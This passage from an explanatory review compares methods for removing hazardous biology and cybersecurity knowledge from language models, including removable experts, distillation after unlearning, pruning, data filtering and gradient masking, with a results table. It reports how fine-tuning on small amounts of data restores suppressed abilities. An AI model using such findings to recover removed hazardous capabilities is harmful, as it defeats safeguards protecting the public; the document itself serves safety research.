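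The experts seem to hold much of the knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But in Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU clean-up caused the rest of the drop. Fine-tuning quickly undoes the effects of RMU, which may be why Intern-S2 recovered the most.

The method reduced the models' general ability. Qwen's MMLU score fell 5.2 points compared with the original model. The paper reports a drop of less than 3 points, but that figure covers only the effect of removing the experts after the other changes had been made. Biology and health subjects accounted for most of the MMLU losses. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma also lowered its score on maths word problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, although fine-tuning later restored most of the lost points.

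### Training a fresh model to imitate a suppressed one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to give the same token probabilities as another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to show why suppression is so easy to undo. Their teacher had not been trained on Korean. One student had already been trained on Korean and the other started with random weights, and both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the first learned it quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the teacher.

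Training the first student to match the teacher had hidden its Korean without removing it. The second student started with no Korean and could learn only from the teacher's outputs. A developer can therefore suppress an ability in one model with ordinary unlearning, then train a fresh model to imitate that model. Lee and colleagues found that this slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods they tried, although it helped less when the ability had been poorly suppressed in the teacher. The developer needs to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

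The drawback is the cost of training another model. To reduce it, the researchers damaged the suppressed model instead of starting again:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.2 + 0.012 = 0.212. The damaged model then learns to imitate the version from before the noise was added. A larger α destroys more of the hidden ability, but the repair requires more computing. At the strongest settings, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computing to produce.

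Those models had 100 million weights. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015% as much as it was originally trained on. Developers who already distil large models into smaller ones could suppress a dangerous ability first at little extra cost.

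A pruned model could also serve as the teacher, which might fix pruning's weakness against fine-tuning. But the student would copy any harmful ability that remained in the teacher's probabilities. The pruned GPT-2, for example, could still predict other people's toxic posts, so a student trained to imitate it on such posts might learn to write them. The developer would have to filter the text used for distillation.

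### How these approaches compare with pruning

| Approach | Computing needed | Labels needed | Loss of other abilities | Resistance to relearning | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning with B-TAP | Passes over a few hundred answers, plus a search | 412 harmful and 412 ordinary answers | About 4 points of trivia accuracy in two models, with larger losses in instruction following | 30 examples restored much of the harmful output | 32 billion weights |
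| Data filtering | A full training run, plus under 1% for the classifier | Decisions about all the training text | None found in unrelated subjects | Resisted 300 million tokens | About 7 billion |
| Selective gradient masking | A full run, about 5–6% less efficient | Some dangerous and some safe text | Noticeable in neighbouring subjects | 92 million tokens to recover | 254 million |
| Removable modules | About one full run | Dangerous text by topic, with gaps allowed | Small | Close to filtering, tested with 0.5 million tokens | 5 billion |
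| Removable experts | Further training of a finished model | Collections of hazardous and ordinary text | About 5 points of MMLU in Qwen | Unclear for the released model | 35 billion |
| Distillation after unlearning | 60–80% of a full run | About 0.01% of the training text | MMLU 4.88% lower in Gemma-2-2B | Close to filtering in small models | 2 billion |

Pruning takes by far the least computation, and anyone can apply it to an existing model. With filtering or masking, a developer who overlooks a dangerous topic has to train the model again. But models trained with those methods resist relearning much better, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the pruning test measured whether harmful answers came back, while the masking test measured how well a model predicted biology text.

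The methods also suit different dangers. Removing a model's knowledge of virology makes sense because few users need the most hazardous parts. Writing a phishing email or a racist joke requires only ordinary knowledge, so there is no comparable topic to remove, but B-TAP can still reduce such output.

Gradient routing may eventually be able to target behaviour too. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple game-playing agent with one module for reaching diamonds and another for reaching ghosts, then steered it towards the diamonds by relying on the first module. With labels for 5% of the outcomes, their method matched others that used six times as many labels. But the agent only had to move around a five-by-five grid, which is far simpler than writing malware. For now, a developer could filter the most dangerous subjects out of the training data and prune the finished model to reduce other harmful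 answers, but none of these studies tests that combination.
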